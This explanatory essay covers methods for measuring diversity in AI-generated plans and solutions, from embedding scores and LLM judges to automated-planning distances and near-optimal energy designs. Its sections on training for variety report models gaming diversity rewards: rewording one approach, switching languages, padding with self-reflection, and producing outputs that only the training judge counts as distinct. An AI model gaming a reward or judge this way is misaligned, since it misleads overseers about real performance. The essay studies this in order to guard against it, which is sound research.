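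Su and colleagues' benchmark of 21 measures splits diversity into three parts: how many groups there are, how evenly items are spread over them, and how far apart the groups lie. They varied one part at a time and checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly. On Wikipedia sentences, the Vendi score had an average rank correlation of 0.77 with the correct order. Graph Entropy, which is based on how evenly each item's distances to the others are spread, did best, at 0.88. Su and colleagues advise against using the mean at all. Every measure responded to more than one of the three parts, so you can't tell from a higher score which part changed. Each dataset had 10,000 items, so the ranking of measures may not hold for a set of five plans.

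### When plans share a vocabulary

The Vendi score is only as good as the similarities used to compute it. Suppose the council receives five plans that take different approaches but all describe the same river, streets and budget, and an embedding model gives every pair a similarity of 0.8. The eigenvalues are 0.84 and four of 0.04, so the Vendi score is 1.94, equivalent to fewer than two distinct plans.

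Five rewordings of the levee plan could also have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, which would produce the same table and the same score of 1.94. No formula that uses only the table can distinguish the two cases, because the model gave both sets of plans the same similarities.

This can affect comparisons between sets less than it affects the scores themselves. If plans with different approaches have a similarity of 0.8 and plans with the same approach have a similarity of 1, the council's original set scores 1.52 and a set with five different approaches scores 1.94. The second set still scores higher, but the gap is 0.42 instead of 2.41.

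### Thresholds

One way to get back to a count is to choose a distance cutoff and treat any two plans closer than that as the same. The count can then depend more on the cutoff than on the plans, because every set counts as one plan if the cutoff is too high, and every plan counts as different if it is too low.

Even with a fixed cutoff, the number of groups depends on the grouping rule. For example, a set might contain a levee plan, a plan for temporary barriers, and a third plan that combines them. The combined plan is 0.3 from each of the other two, which are 0.5 apart. With a cutoff of 0.4, a rule that joins any two plans within the cutoff puts all three in one group, because the combined plan links the other two. A rule that requires every pair in a group to be within the cutoff gives two groups.

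*One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) shows how much these choices can change a result. For 73 websites, the order-2 Vendi score was 12.0. Sorting the same sites into six types, and counting each site that fitted none as its own type, gave an order-2 effective number of 6.0. Cropping the pages raised the Vendi score to as much as 16.3. Reporting only one of these figures would give readers a false sense of precision.

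### Very small sets

In a set of five plans, a single judgment about grouping can greatly change the score. A council member might have objected earlier to grouping temporary barriers with a levee. If the council agrees, its groups become 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the mean distance rises from 0.70 to 0.90 and the effective number from 2.59 to 3.79, even though the plans are the same. With so few plans, it makes sense to calculate the score under each defensible grouping and report the range.

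A set can also score higher just because it contains more plans. A Vendi score of 2.59 is about half the maximum for five plans but about an eighth of the maximum for twenty. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (Ospanov and Farnia, 2024) found that with one common similarity function, the Vendi score of a collection of photographs was still rising at 20,000 images, while with cosine similarity it had almost levelled off by 5,000. Five plans are far too few to estimate how varied a model's plans are in general, though their score can still describe those five.

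Bootstrapping, the usual way to put a margin of error on a statistic, doesn't work well here either. It samples the data with replacement, so it repeats some items and omits others. Five draws from five different plans contain only about 3.4 different plans on average, which lowers the score. *One Tool, One Taste?* rejects bootstrapping for this reason. It instead leaves out one website at a time, which gives a 95% interval of 9.1 to 15.0 around its score of 12.0, a wide range for 73 websites.

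### Scores from different embedding models

Embedding models differ in how far apart they place the same texts. If one model gives every pair of five flood plans a similarity of 0.8, the set has a Vendi score of 1.94. If another model gives every pair 0.3, the same set has a score of 4.32. The council can therefore compare the scores of two companies' drafts only if the same model embedded both.

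The essay comparison in the emb-diversity paper by Su and colleagues has an extreme example. The human essays had a Vendi score of 89.0 with embeddings meant to capture meaning and 3.3 with embeddings meant to capture style, but that doesn't mean they were 27 times as varied in meaning as in style.

This also rules out any general pass mark, such as "a good set scores at least 3". The council could instead use the same model to score two sets of its own, one made of five rewordings of a single plan and one made of five plans that its engineers agree are different. It could then compare a new set's score with those two scores.

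### What the product-idea scores establish

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, which a journal accepted in July 2026, applies several of these scores to five datasets. One is the paper's own and contains ideas for student products costing under $50. The other four come from three earlier studies. The table gives the mean cosine similarity within each pool of ideas, so lower numbers mean more variety. Where an entry is a range, it covers several ways of prompting the AI.

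| Task | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Products for students | 0.221 | 0.414–0.428 |
| Unmet needs in a circular economy | 0.254 | 0.448–0.642 |
| Solutions to those needs | 0.382 | 0.559–0.678 |
| Consequences of unusual events | 0.112 | 0.270 |
| Unusual uses for objects | 0.172 | 0.190 |

The AI pool was less varied in all 16 comparisons behind the table. The gap varied a great deal and was smallest for unusual uses, where the AI was the older GPT-3.

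The researchers also tried two other scores, each in 16 comparisons, and the AI pools were less varied in all 32. The first score, similarity to the centroid, adds little because it is nearly the square root of the average pairwise similarity. In the consequences data, the average pairwise similarities of 0.112 and 0.270 have square roots of 0.335 and 0.520, and the study reports centroid similarities of 0.334 and 0.519. The second score is more informative. It is the average link length in the shortest network that connects every idea, so identical ideas add links of length zero. With perfect distances, this score depends only on the number of groups and the number of ideas, not on the size of each group.

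Writing style doesn't explain much of the gap either. The researchers had a model rewrite all 400 product ideas in one neutral style, and 80–90% of the gap remained. Together, these results are strong evidence that the ideas in the AI pools were closer together in content, as the embedding model represents it.

The average similarities don't show how many different ideas each pool contained. An average of 0.414 could come from many copies of a few products or from a hundred different products whose descriptions all mention dorm rooms and backpacks. Likewise, the human pool's average of 0.221 limits the order-2 Vendi score of its 200 ideas to about 20, even if no two students proposed the same thing.

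The gap may also come partly from the number of sources, not only from the difference between people and AI. The human product ideas came from a class of 50 students, while each AI pool came from one model. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a different student persona in each session, its mean distance rose from 0.679 to 0.757, close to the students' 0.773. A pool that mixed ideas from four companies' models reached 0.763, which was not significantly different from the students' score. The newest model in the study dates from February 2025, so the results are weak evidence of the size of the gap today.

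The students could also choose which problem to solve. Much of the distance between a laptop stand and a strap for water bottles comes from the different needs they meet. The council's plans all address one flood, so they could look far more alike than the students' ideas and still offer several ways to deal with the river.

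## Sorting plans by approach, and what happens when the score is a target

The council mainly wants to know how many different ways of dealing with the river it has. It can find out most directly by sorting the plans into groups that share an approach and counting the groups. People can do this for five plans, and a model judge can do it for thousands. Differences in wording don't affect the count if the sorting is done well, but the count becomes much less trustworthy once a developer trains a model to raise it.

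### From a definition to a count

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Define what makes two plans the same.
2. Have people label some pairs of plans as the same or different.
3. Adjust the judge's instructions, then check its verdicts against labels that played no part in the adjusting.
4. Have the judge sort the whole set.
5. Count the groups.

Studies define sameness differently. Lee and colleagues compare the tools, setup and viewpoint of solutions. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) study open-ended requests such as "tell me a riddle" and judge sameness by usefulness. They count two answers as different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, and as functionally equivalent otherwise. A story retold with new character names is functionally equivalent to the original. The council's temporary barriers would probably count as different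 from the levee, even though the two share an approach.

Definitions also vary within mathematics. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model label two solutions as different if crucial intermediate steps differed, even if the general approach was the same. In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) told their judge to ignore differences in sub-steps. The same solutions could easily form more groups under the first instruction than under the second.

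Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as their judge. With simple instructions, it put some solutions with the same idea into different groups because their notation or checking steps differed. The final instructions were to ignore such differences and to merge groups when in doubt. Under another instruction, two solutions usually belong together if the same one-sentence explanation of why the method works fits both. This test would work well for plans. For example, "it keeps the river out" fits the levee, the flood wall and the temporary barriers.

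The researchers wrote these instructions using other examples and saved their 80 human-labelled pairs for the final check. The judge agreed with the human labels on 85% of the pairs, but it was reliable only where people found the answer clear. It disagreed with the annotators on only two of the 64 pairs where both had given the same answer. It must therefore have matched only about six of the other 16, where the annotators had split and the researchers had settled the label, which is no better than a coin flip.

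A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also reached 85%, but its errors followed a different pattern. It matched about 57 of the 64 clear pairs and 11 of the 16 disputed ones. A council that checks a judge should look at the clear cases separately, because the overall rate doesn't show how many of the judge's mistakes are ones no person would make.

### Asking about pairs or sorting the whole set

A judge can compare plans two at a time or sort them all together. Comparing pairs is slow for large sets, because 64 plans make 2,016 pairs. The answers can also contradict one another when some plans combine others, as happens with distance cutoffs. A judge might call a plan that mixes a levee and a buyout the same as the levee plan and the same as the buyout plan, yet call those two plans different.

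Zhang and colleagues avoid most of the comparisons by taking answers one at a time and comparing each with one randomly chosen member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. When verdicts contradict each other, the number of groups can depend on the order of the answers. If the levee and the buyout come first, they form two groups, and the combined plan joins one of them. If the order is levee, combined plan, buyout, the combined plan joins the levee's group. The buyout then has a 50% chance of being compared with the combined plan and joining the same group, which leaves only one group.

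Sorting the whole set at once avoids contradictions because every plan goes into exactly one group, but it also hides that a plan combining approaches was hard to place. Large sets also need a workaround, so Lee and colleagues gave their judge at most eight solutions at a time, picked one representative from each group it formed, and had it sort the representatives. Each solution was then placed in the same group as its representative, so a mistake in the first round could misplace several solutions at once. Sorting up to 64 solutions to each of 150 problems cost about $7.

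Even an accurate sort can mislead if it includes incoherent plans. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) had a judge compare pairs of responses, grouped them, and calculated the entropy of the groups, from which the order-1 Hill number is calculated. In mathematics, a Llama model had higher entropy than the Qwen models but improved less on new problems. Its lead in entropy disappeared when the researchers counted only responses whose reasoning supported the final answer.

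Checking final answers doesn't remove bad reasoning. In an example from Lee and colleagues, two of six "correct" solutions put the right angle at the wrong corner of a triangle and still get the right length. Plans have no final answer to check, so a judge can only assess their steps.

### A trained classifier instead of a judge

Zhang and colleagues sorted answers with a small language model they trained themselves, rather than by prompting a large one. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and used 1,000 of them to train the model to predict whether two answers are functionally equivalent. It was right on 79% of the other 100 pairs, though an appendix gives 71%. Li and colleagues trained a similar classifier on the same labels and got 78%. It beat GPT-4o and o1-mini at matching the human labels, but those models date from 2024, so this is weak evidence about how well current models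 would judge.

The original classifier accepts only 512 tokens, or word pieces, which is less than a page of text. Li and colleagues' version accepts 8,192, which would suit plans better. Both were trained on short answers to everyday requests, so a council would probably need newly labelled examples before relying on either for flood plans.

*NoveltyBench* reports the number of groups among k answers. Ten answers from GPT-4o formed 2.9 groups on average, and ten from the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B formed 6.7. A second score combines variety with quality:

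utility = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p^k) × (new₁u₁ + p × new₂u₂ + p² × new₃u₃ + …)

Here u is the quality of each answer out of 10, and "new" is 1 if the answer is the first from its group and 0 otherwise. The reader goes on to the next answer with probability p, which the benchmark sets at 0.8. The small Llama model scored 2.81, below GPT-4o's 3.27, because many of its varied answers were poor.

If all five of the council's plans have a quality of 8, their utility is 4.6 in the original table's order, which puts the three barrier plans first. Moving the basin and the pumps up to second and third place raises it to 5.8. The order matters because the formula assumes that some readers stop early. For a council that reads everything, p is 1 and the formula becomes a simple average, so the utility is 4.8 in any order.

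### Coverage at a fixed number of samples

To compare sets of different sizes, Lee and colleagues use cov@N, the expected number of approaches among N correct solutions. They collect M correct solutions, sort them into groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, and calculate the chance that a random draw of N solutions includes each group:

cov@N = sum over groups of [1 − C(M − nᵢ, N) ÷ C(M, N)]

C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. The fraction is the chance that the draw includes no items from group i.

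For the council, M is 5 and the group sizes are 3, 1 and 1. If a council member reads two plans at random, the chance of seeing a barrier plan is 90%, the basin 40% and the pumps 40%. These add up to a cov@2 of 1.7 approaches. The same calculation gives a cov@3 of 2.2. A company that supplies 20 plans could report its cov@5, and the council could compare that with the 3 approaches in its own five plans.

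Lee and colleagues set N at 16 and sampled 64 solutions per problem. They used only problems on which every version of their smaller model produced at least 16 correct solutions. This makes the comparison fair, but it also removes the problems that were hardest for the model.

### What more approaches buy

Developers have a practical reason to want a higher count, because Lee and colleagues got better results from candidate sets that covered more approaches. They used problems that each had at least three workable approaches. GPT-5.2 described the approaches, and other models solved each problem several times with each approach. The table shows how often the most common answer in a set of 16 candidates was right.

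| Model | One approach | Two approaches | Four approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1% | 62.9% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.0% | 51.4% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2% | 69.6% | 71.6% |

With two of the models, four solutions by four different approaches did about as well as 16 solutions by the same approach. Llama's most common answer was right 45.6% of the time with the four solutions and 45.0% with the 16. The figures for GPT-4o-mini were 66.0% and 65.2%.

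The gain was smaller when a model had to generate the approaches itself. In that case, GPT-4o-mini improved from 67.4% with one approach to 69.8% with four. Many problems also have too few approaches for this to matter. About a third of the problems in the main collection passed the researchers' filter, compared with under 1% in an easier collection.

The model must also be able to carry out the approaches. Lee and colleagues trained one copy of a model on responses that solved each problem in three ways, and another copy on responses that presented one method in three formats. On problems where the model could carry out the alternative approaches, the copy trained on different approaches was 11.7 percentage points more accurate. On 30 problems where only a stronger model could carry them out, the gap was 3.5 points (95% interval −0.4 to 7.5). Likewise, a buyout adds little to the council's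 choice if the town has neither the money nor the legal power to buy homes.

### Rewarding varied text

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, software scores them, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Rewarding only correct answers tends to narrow the range of approaches the model tries, so several teams have added a reward for variety.

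Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, tried two such rewards:

text reward = average of (1 − BLEU) between this attempt and each of the others

equation reward = (formulas found only in this attempt) ÷ (all formulas in this attempt)

When they also rewarded variety in wrong answers, responses became extremely long and accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor. Their final method rewards variety only in correct answers, and it improved accuracy. They also had a model rank the responses for qualities such as completeness and logical consistency, and their method came first 76.4% of the time. They take this as evidence that the variety was meaningful, but a ranking of single responses can't establish that.

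Lee and colleagues retrained models with these rewards, and with another that rewards distance between embeddings, and then counted approaches.

| Training reward | cov@16, smaller model | cov@16, larger model | Smaller model, mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 2.30 | 1.96 | not applicable |
| Correctness only | 1.79 | 1.76 | 1.71 ± 0.09 |
| Plus embedding variety | 1.85 | 1.51 | 1.69 ± 0.14 |
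| Plus text variety | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.61 ± 0.09 |
| Plus equation variety | 1.88 | 1.57 | 1.75 ± 0.12 |

Every trained model covered fewer approaches than it had before training, and with the second judge this also held for the smaller model. The differences between the rewards are less certain. Results from repeated runs of the smaller model overlap, so we can't say that rewarding varied text reduced coverage more than rewarding correctness alone. Rewarding varied text didn't help coverage, even though the text and equation scores stayed high.

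To find out where the text score came from, the researchers split it in two. If a is the share of pairs that have the same approach, then:

text score = a × (average distance within approaches) + (1 − a) × (average distance between approaches)

In the council's set, a is 0.3. Suppose the average distance is 0.4 for pairs of plans that share an approach and 0.7 for other pairs, which gives a score of 0.61. Rewording the three barrier plans until they are also 0.7 apart would raise the score to 0.70 without adding an approach. Something similar happened in training, where 80.6% of the rise in the text score between steps 25 and 100 came from pairs with the same approach. The equation score likewise rose sharply in sets with one approach and hardly changed in sets with two.

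Li and colleagues saw a cruder version of this when they rewarded responses for four-word sequences that appeared in no other attempt. On mathematics problems, the model often earned this reward by switching to another language or adding reflections on how hard the problem was. One response continued after its final answer with sections on what it had learned and how it would rate its own performance.

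### Rewarding a judge's verdict

The obvious remedy is to reward the number of approaches instead. During training, Lee and colleagues had a judge sort each set of correct attempts by approach, and they gave higher rewards to attempts in smaller groups. They used an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as the judge because running GPT-5.2 throughout training would have cost too much. They tried three rewards for an attempt in a group of size n: 1/n, 1/√n, and a smoothed version of 1/√n. With 1/n, the rewards in each group add up to 1, so the total reward equals the number of approaches the judge identifies.

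GPT-5.2 took no part in the training and served as a held-out judge. The table gives cov@16 according to both judges.

| Training reward | Held-out judge | Training judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| Correctness only | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| Plus 1/√n | 1.43 | 1.66 |
| Plus smoothed 1/√n | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| Plus 1/n | 1.49 | 1.71 |

All three rewards left the model with fewer approaches than training on correctness alone did, as counted by the held-out judge. In the run with 1/√n, coverage fell by 18% as measured by the training judge and by 38% as measured by the held-out judge. A team with only the training judge could have wrongly concluded that the smoothed reward was better than training on correctness alone, because it appeared to win by 1.79 to 1.70.

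Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to produce solutions that only the training judge classified as different. This is probably right, because the judges' verdicts diverged during training. But the human labels used to calibrate GPT-5.2 cover solutions from models without this training, so GPT-5.2 may also have made new kinds of mistakes on outputs from later in training. The experiment also used only one small model.

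### More favourable results

Li and colleagues had better results with their classifier. Their reward is each response's quality score multiplied by the share of the other responses that the classifier labels as different from it. If two of four jokes use the same pun, each of those two gets 2/3 of its quality score, and the other two keep all of theirs. The table compares this reward with the alternatives. The first column of results is for a Llama model on open-ended requests, and the others are for a Qwen model on competition mathematics.

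| Training reward | Groups among ten answers | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 2.08 | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Quality × new four-word runs | 3.59 | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Quality × classifier | 5.49 | 26.9% | 61.0% |

Before any of this training, the Llama model's ten answers formed 5.28 groups, so the classifier reward prevented a large loss of variety. However, the classifier that produced the 5.49 learned from the same human labels as the one in the reward, so it isn't an independent check. When the researchers asked a trained model four times where to shop for a leather wallet, it recommended Bellroy twice, with different reasons. They describe those two answers as meaningfully distinct, which is a reason for caution, because a shopper would still have only three suggestions.

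The mathematics results don't depend on how the classifier measures variety, so they are good evidence that the reward improved the model, but weaker evidence that it added approaches. Lee and colleagues' 1/n reward raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts from 64.4% to 66.2%, while the held-out count of approaches fell.

Hu, Wang and colleagues also have a judge sort the attempts by approach, and their method gives more weight to correct attempts in small groups. To check the approaches by hand, they collected published methods for 20 competition problems and counted how many appeared among the correct solutions in 32 attempts. The trained model covered more methods than the untrained one on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it covered all five known methods, while the untrained model covered two.

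This is the best evidence that rewarding a judge's verdict can work, but the comparison doesn't include a model trained on correctness alone. It also fixes the number of attempts, not the number of correct solutions, so a model that gets more answers right has more chances to show a second method. Lee and colleagues' measure removes that advantage, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### What this means for a planner

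None of these experiments trained a model to write plans for a town. The problem is probably worse there, because plans are harder to check than mathematics. A model rewarded for varied text could describe the same levee as an engineering project, a financial investment and a community project. A model rewarded for a judge's verdict could give each version its own name and guiding principle. In both cases the plans would score high, but the council would have only one approach.

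Asking for variety is safer than training for it because asking doesn't train the model to satisfy a judge, but the wording matters. Zhang and colleagues found that telling models to give unique answers helped only a little. Letting the models see their earlier answers and asking for a different one worked much better, and brought the variety of three leading models of the time roughly level with that of a group of eight people.

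Choosing among drafts by score brings back some of the danger, because it favors drafts that the judge overrates. Suppose a company generates 100 plan sets that each contain three approaches, and its judge wrongly counts four in 5% of them. If the company keeps the highest-scoring set, it has a 99% chance of picking one with an inflated score. A second judge with the same error rate but independent mistakes would have only a 5% chance of making the same error on that set.

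Held-out judges help for this reason, but two language models rarely make fully independent mistakes. Both may prefer AI-written alternatives, for example, and both may be poor at noticing what is missing. A held-out judge also stops being independent if developers keep whichever version of a planner it scores highest. The two judges' scores can also differ before training, as they did in Lee and colleagues' experiment, so a change in the gap between the scores is a better warning than the gap itself.

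New human labels are the best protection, particularly on plans from the trained planner. Labelling thousands of drafts would be expensive, but the final five plans make only ten pairs, which the town's engineers can compare themselves.

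## Comparing what plans do

The town's engineers would probably compare two plans by what each would have people do and what would happen as a result. Software can make a similar comparison if each plan comes with a list of actions and effects, or if a numerical model can predict its results. Rewording a plan affects neither kind of comparison, but someone has to decide which actions, effects or results to record.

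### Plans as sequences of actions

Automated planning is a branch of AI that treats a problem as a start state, a goal and a set of possible actions. The start state lists the facts that are true now. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start state to the goal.

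Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011), in *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, compare two plans by their actions, their causal links or the states they pass through. A causal link records that one action makes a fact true and a later action, or the goal, needs that fact. The distance for actions works like n-gram distance, with actions in place of n-grams:

action distance(A, B) = 1 − (actions in both plans) ÷ (actions in either plan)

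Causal-link distance uses the same formula with links in place of actions. State distance lines up the two plans step by step and compares the facts that are true after each step:

state distance(A, B) = average over steps of [1 − (facts true in both states) ÷ (facts true in either state)]

Suppose the council has two versions of the levee plan. In the first, the town issues a bond, buys land and builds the levee. In the second, it raises a tax instead of issuing a bond, and the other steps are the same. Both the bond and the tax provide the money the town needs to buy the land and build the levee. The town also needs the land before it can build.

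| Basis | In both plans | In either plan | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Causal links | 2 | 6 | 0.67 |
| States | Everything | Everything | 0 |

The state distance is 0 because after each step both towns have the same things: money, then money and land, then money, land and a levee. If the list of facts also included debt, the state distance would be 0.36. Whether this distance can reflect the difference between borrowing and taxing therefore depends on which facts the list's writer chose to include.

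Plans of different lengths require another rule. Nguyen and colleagues offer two. The first counts each extra step as a complete difference, and the second assumes that the shorter plan stays in its final state. For one pair of plans with no actions in common, the first rule gives a distance of 0.72 and the second gives 0.50.

### Padding, reordering and swapping

Adding pointless steps makes a plan look different. If the bond plan ended with three public ceremonies that changed nothing, it would share three of six actions with the original. The action distance would be 0.5, as large as the distance between the bond and the tax. The state distance would also be 0.5 under the first rule for unequal lengths, but 0 under the second.

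This happens in practice. Roberts, Howe and Ray (2014), in *Evaluating Diversity In Classical Planning*, found that nearly every planning program they tested produced plans with loops of useless actions, such as lifting a crate and putting it down again. Some plans had 10 to 30 extra actions. The researchers propose two checks:

- **Uniqueness** counts the plans that remain after removing those that only pad or reorder another plan.
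- **The parsimony ratio** is the length of the shortest working plan that uses only a plan's own actions, divided by the length of the plan. A ratio of 1 means no padding.

A set of plans can score well on uniqueness or diversity and still contain a lot of padding. On a benchmark about moving crates between depots, one program produced 1,848 plans, only 54 of them unique. Another produced 18,038 plans, 17,991 of them unique, but their average parsimony ratio was 0.53, so about half of a typical plan was padding. On a delivery benchmark, two of the four programs produced the most diverse sets for 18 of 20 problems. Their plans also had the most padding, with average ratios of 0.73 and 0.74, compared with 0.95 and 0.98 for the other two programs.

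Reordering a plan's actions doesn't change action distance, which ignores order, but it can raise state distance. If one plan trains crews and then buys pumps, and another does the reverse, their states differ completely after the first step and match after the second. The state distance is 0.5, although the town probably wouldn't care which came first.

The order of actions sometimes matters. Suppose a town plans to build a levee and buy out the houses nearest the river. If the levee comes first, the families in those houses could face several more years of flooding. Action distance would treat this schedule and one that starts with the buyouts as the same plan.

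Swapping one resource for another causes a larger error. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2023) compares two 15-step plans that differ only in whether they use truck 0 or truck 1. Nine steps in each plan name the truck, so the plans share only 6 of 24 distinct actions and have a distance of 0.75. Checking for uniqueness doesn't help, because neither plan contains the other.

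Their remedy compares when each plan achieves each part of the goal, and it correctly treats the two truck plans as identical. It suits problems with several separate goals, such as delivering three crates. If the council's only goal is to keep houses dry, the measure would compare when each plan achieves that, but not how it does so.

Bryce's *Landmark-Based Plan Distance Measures for Diverse Planning* comes closer to comparing approaches by using disjunctive landmarks. A disjunctive landmark is a list of facts, and every valid plan must make at least one of them true. For the town, the list might be that a barrier holds the river back, a basin stores the water, pumps remove it, or the houses are somewhere else. Two plans differ if they satisfy different items on the list. Planning software can look for landmarks in a formally described problem, but the council would have to write the list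 itself.

The council's plans are also prose, so someone would first have to turn them into actions. One person might write "build the levee" as a single action and another might split it into eight, and these two versions of the same plan would then have a distance of 1 from each other. *Measuring Plan Diversity* (Goldman and Kuter) proposes a distance based on compression, which is small when compressing two plans together takes much less space than compressing them separately. However, *Behaviour Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2024) points out that this method also has trouble when plans use different names for the same thing.

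### Counting behaviours

Behaviour planning starts by asking the user which differences matter. The user names some features, and a function works out the value of each feature for each plan. The possible combinations of values form a grid, and each cell of the grid is one "behaviour". The score is the number of cells that the set occupies:

behaviour count = number of different combinations (feature 1, feature 2, …, feature n) among the plans

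Abdelwahed and colleagues' 2024 paper illustrates this with rovers that collect soil, rock and images. The user cares about the order of the samples and the number of rovers. Two sets of three plans get the following scores, with the summed distances scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

| Score | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Summed distance between actions | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Summed distance between states | 0.47 | 0.29 |
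| Behaviour count | 2 | 3 |

Set A scores higher on both distances, although two of its plans do the same thing from the user's perspective. A mean distance would rank the sets in the same order, because both sets contain three plans.

For example, suppose three engineering firms submit flood plans. Two propose a levee and the third proposes a basin, and each firm describes every step in its own way. No two plans share an action, so the three distances are all 1 and add up to 3. Another firm submits a levee plan, a basin plan and a pump plan. Each has the same four administrative steps and two steps of its own, so every pair shares four of the eight actions in the two plans. Those distances are all 0.5 and add up to 1.5. If the only feature is the approach, the first set has two behaviours and the second has three. The summed distance wrongly ranks the first set higher because it gives a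 change of surveyor the same weight as a change from a levee to a basin.

With a behaviour count, the user can also see which feature differs between two plans in different cells, whereas a distance of 0.55 doesn't show how they differ. When two sets occupy the same number of cells, the user can compare how many values of each feature they cover. One set might have four sampling orders, all with one rover, and another might have two orders, each with two different rover counts. Both sets have a count of four, so which is better depends on whether the user cares more about sampling order or the number of rovers.

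The same grid can guide the search for plans. The program in the 2024 paper finds a plan, forbids its cell, and looks for a plan in another cell. If it stops because no cell is left, rather than because it ran out of time, then no other valid plan within the cost limit would add a new behaviour. Asking a language model for more drafts until it repeats itself does not guarantee this.

The paper tested this program on 1,450 problems from 41 domains. In one comparison, programs had to find five plans of the shortest possible length. On the 183 problems that both the new program and a rival solved, the new program covered 812 cells and the rival covered 653, even though the rival generated many plans and kept the five that covered the most cells. But the new program solved only 213 problems in total, while the rival solved 559. The result is also not evidence that people would find the new program's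 plans more varied, because the test used generic features such as plan length and the order of goals.

*Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) extends the method to problems that have a simulator but no written list of preconditions and effects. An evaluation from January 2026, Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues' *From Stories to Cities to Games* (2026), applies one version or the other to three cases:

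| Case | Feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A story about Aladdin | Who marries whom at the end | Three plots with different endings |
| Land use in St Andrews, Scotland | Scores for sustainability and for the mix of land uses | Two plans |
| Part of a Super Mario level | Whether Mario kills an enemy or avoids them all | One plan of each kind |

These cases show that people can apply the method to quite different problems, but not that it works better than another method, because the evaluation makes no such comparison. The researchers also chose the features themselves instead of asking authors, planners or game designers, and they acknowledge that having to design features is a drawback.

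The St Andrews case is the closest to the council's problem, and it shows how a badly chosen feature can mislead. The sustainability score is the share of land that is green space, commercial or used for facilities, so turning a park into shops leaves it unchanged. Both plans scored highly even though they replaced green space. A resident who cared about parks would need green space as a separate feature. The plans aren't realistic for the town, because the simulator used simple made-up rules for converting land.

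Even a search that covers every reachable combination can miss something important. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) generates future scenarios and counts two as different only if they end with different values for factors the analyst has chosen. Starting from the situation on 1 January 2021, the program produced eight scenarios for conflict among six countries. Five pairs of countries went to war in at least one scenario, including the three pairs that did so in reality by 2026. A set for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the production stops of January 2024. The researchers built the program after all these events, so its successes are weaker evidence than real forecasts would be.

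### Alternatives that cost almost as little

Some problems come with a numerical model that can calculate the cheapest solution. Models of national energy systems, for example, choose how much wind, solar and gas capacity to build. However, the cheapest design may be unacceptable for reasons the model leaves out, such as local opposition. Modelling to generate alternatives, or MGA, deals with this by looking for designs that cost slightly more and differ as much as possible. The designs it considers are:

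near-optimal designs = designs that meet every constraint and cost no more than (1 + ε) × the lowest cost

Here ε is the margin the user will accept. If the cheapest way to protect the town costs $10 million and the council accepts a margin of 10%, any design that protects the town for up to $11 million qualifies.

MGA methods usually run the model many times under the same cost limit, and each run pushes the design in a different direction. The oldest method, hop-skip-jump, steers away from technologies that earlier designs used. Another method finds the most and the least of each technology that the cost limit allows, and others choose directions at random. Most of these methods stop after a preset number of runs without measuring how much they have missed.

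### Measuring the largest remaining gap

Turan, Moret and Bardow (2025), in *ORACLE*, measure what remains by enclosing the near-optimal region between two approximations. The inner one contains all blends of the designs found so far. In a linear model, a blend of two near-optimal designs is also near-optimal, so everything in the inner region is a real option. The outer region contains everything that the known limits haven't yet ruled out. ORACLE then repeats four steps:

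1. Find the point in the outer region that is furthest from the inner region.
2. Stop if that distance is small enough.
3. Otherwise, run the model to find the near-optimal design closest to that point.
4. Add the design to the inner region and, if the point itself wasn't near-optimal, cut it off the outer region.

The distance in the first step is the largest remaining gap:

gap = the largest distance from any point in the outer region to the nearest point in the inner region

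Turan and colleagues measure the distance between designs by the technology that differs most. A gap of 1 gigawatt (GW) therefore means that, for every near-optimal design, some blend of the designs already found differs from it by at most 1 GW in each technology.

In a test on a model of Switzerland's energy system in 2050, ORACLE explored six capacities: solar, onshore wind, nuclear, gas with and without carbon capture, and coal with carbon capture. It reduced the gap to 1 GW in 30 rounds and to 0.1 GW in 144. None of the five other methods reached 1 GW in 200 rounds. Three of them, including the random one, reduced the gap from about 40 GW to about 4.5 GW, while hop-skip-jump hardly improved.

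Much of the gap for those three methods came from loose outer limits, so a gap of 4.5 GW doesn't mean that a method missed designs that far away. Their inner regions had almost the same volume as ORACLE's, so they covered most of the region, but their outer limits were too loose to confirm it. Still, when Turan and colleagues compared these inner regions with ORACLE's much tighter outer region, the gaps remained well above 0.1 GW. Hop-skip-jump did much worse, with an inner region so small that the researchers left it off their chart.

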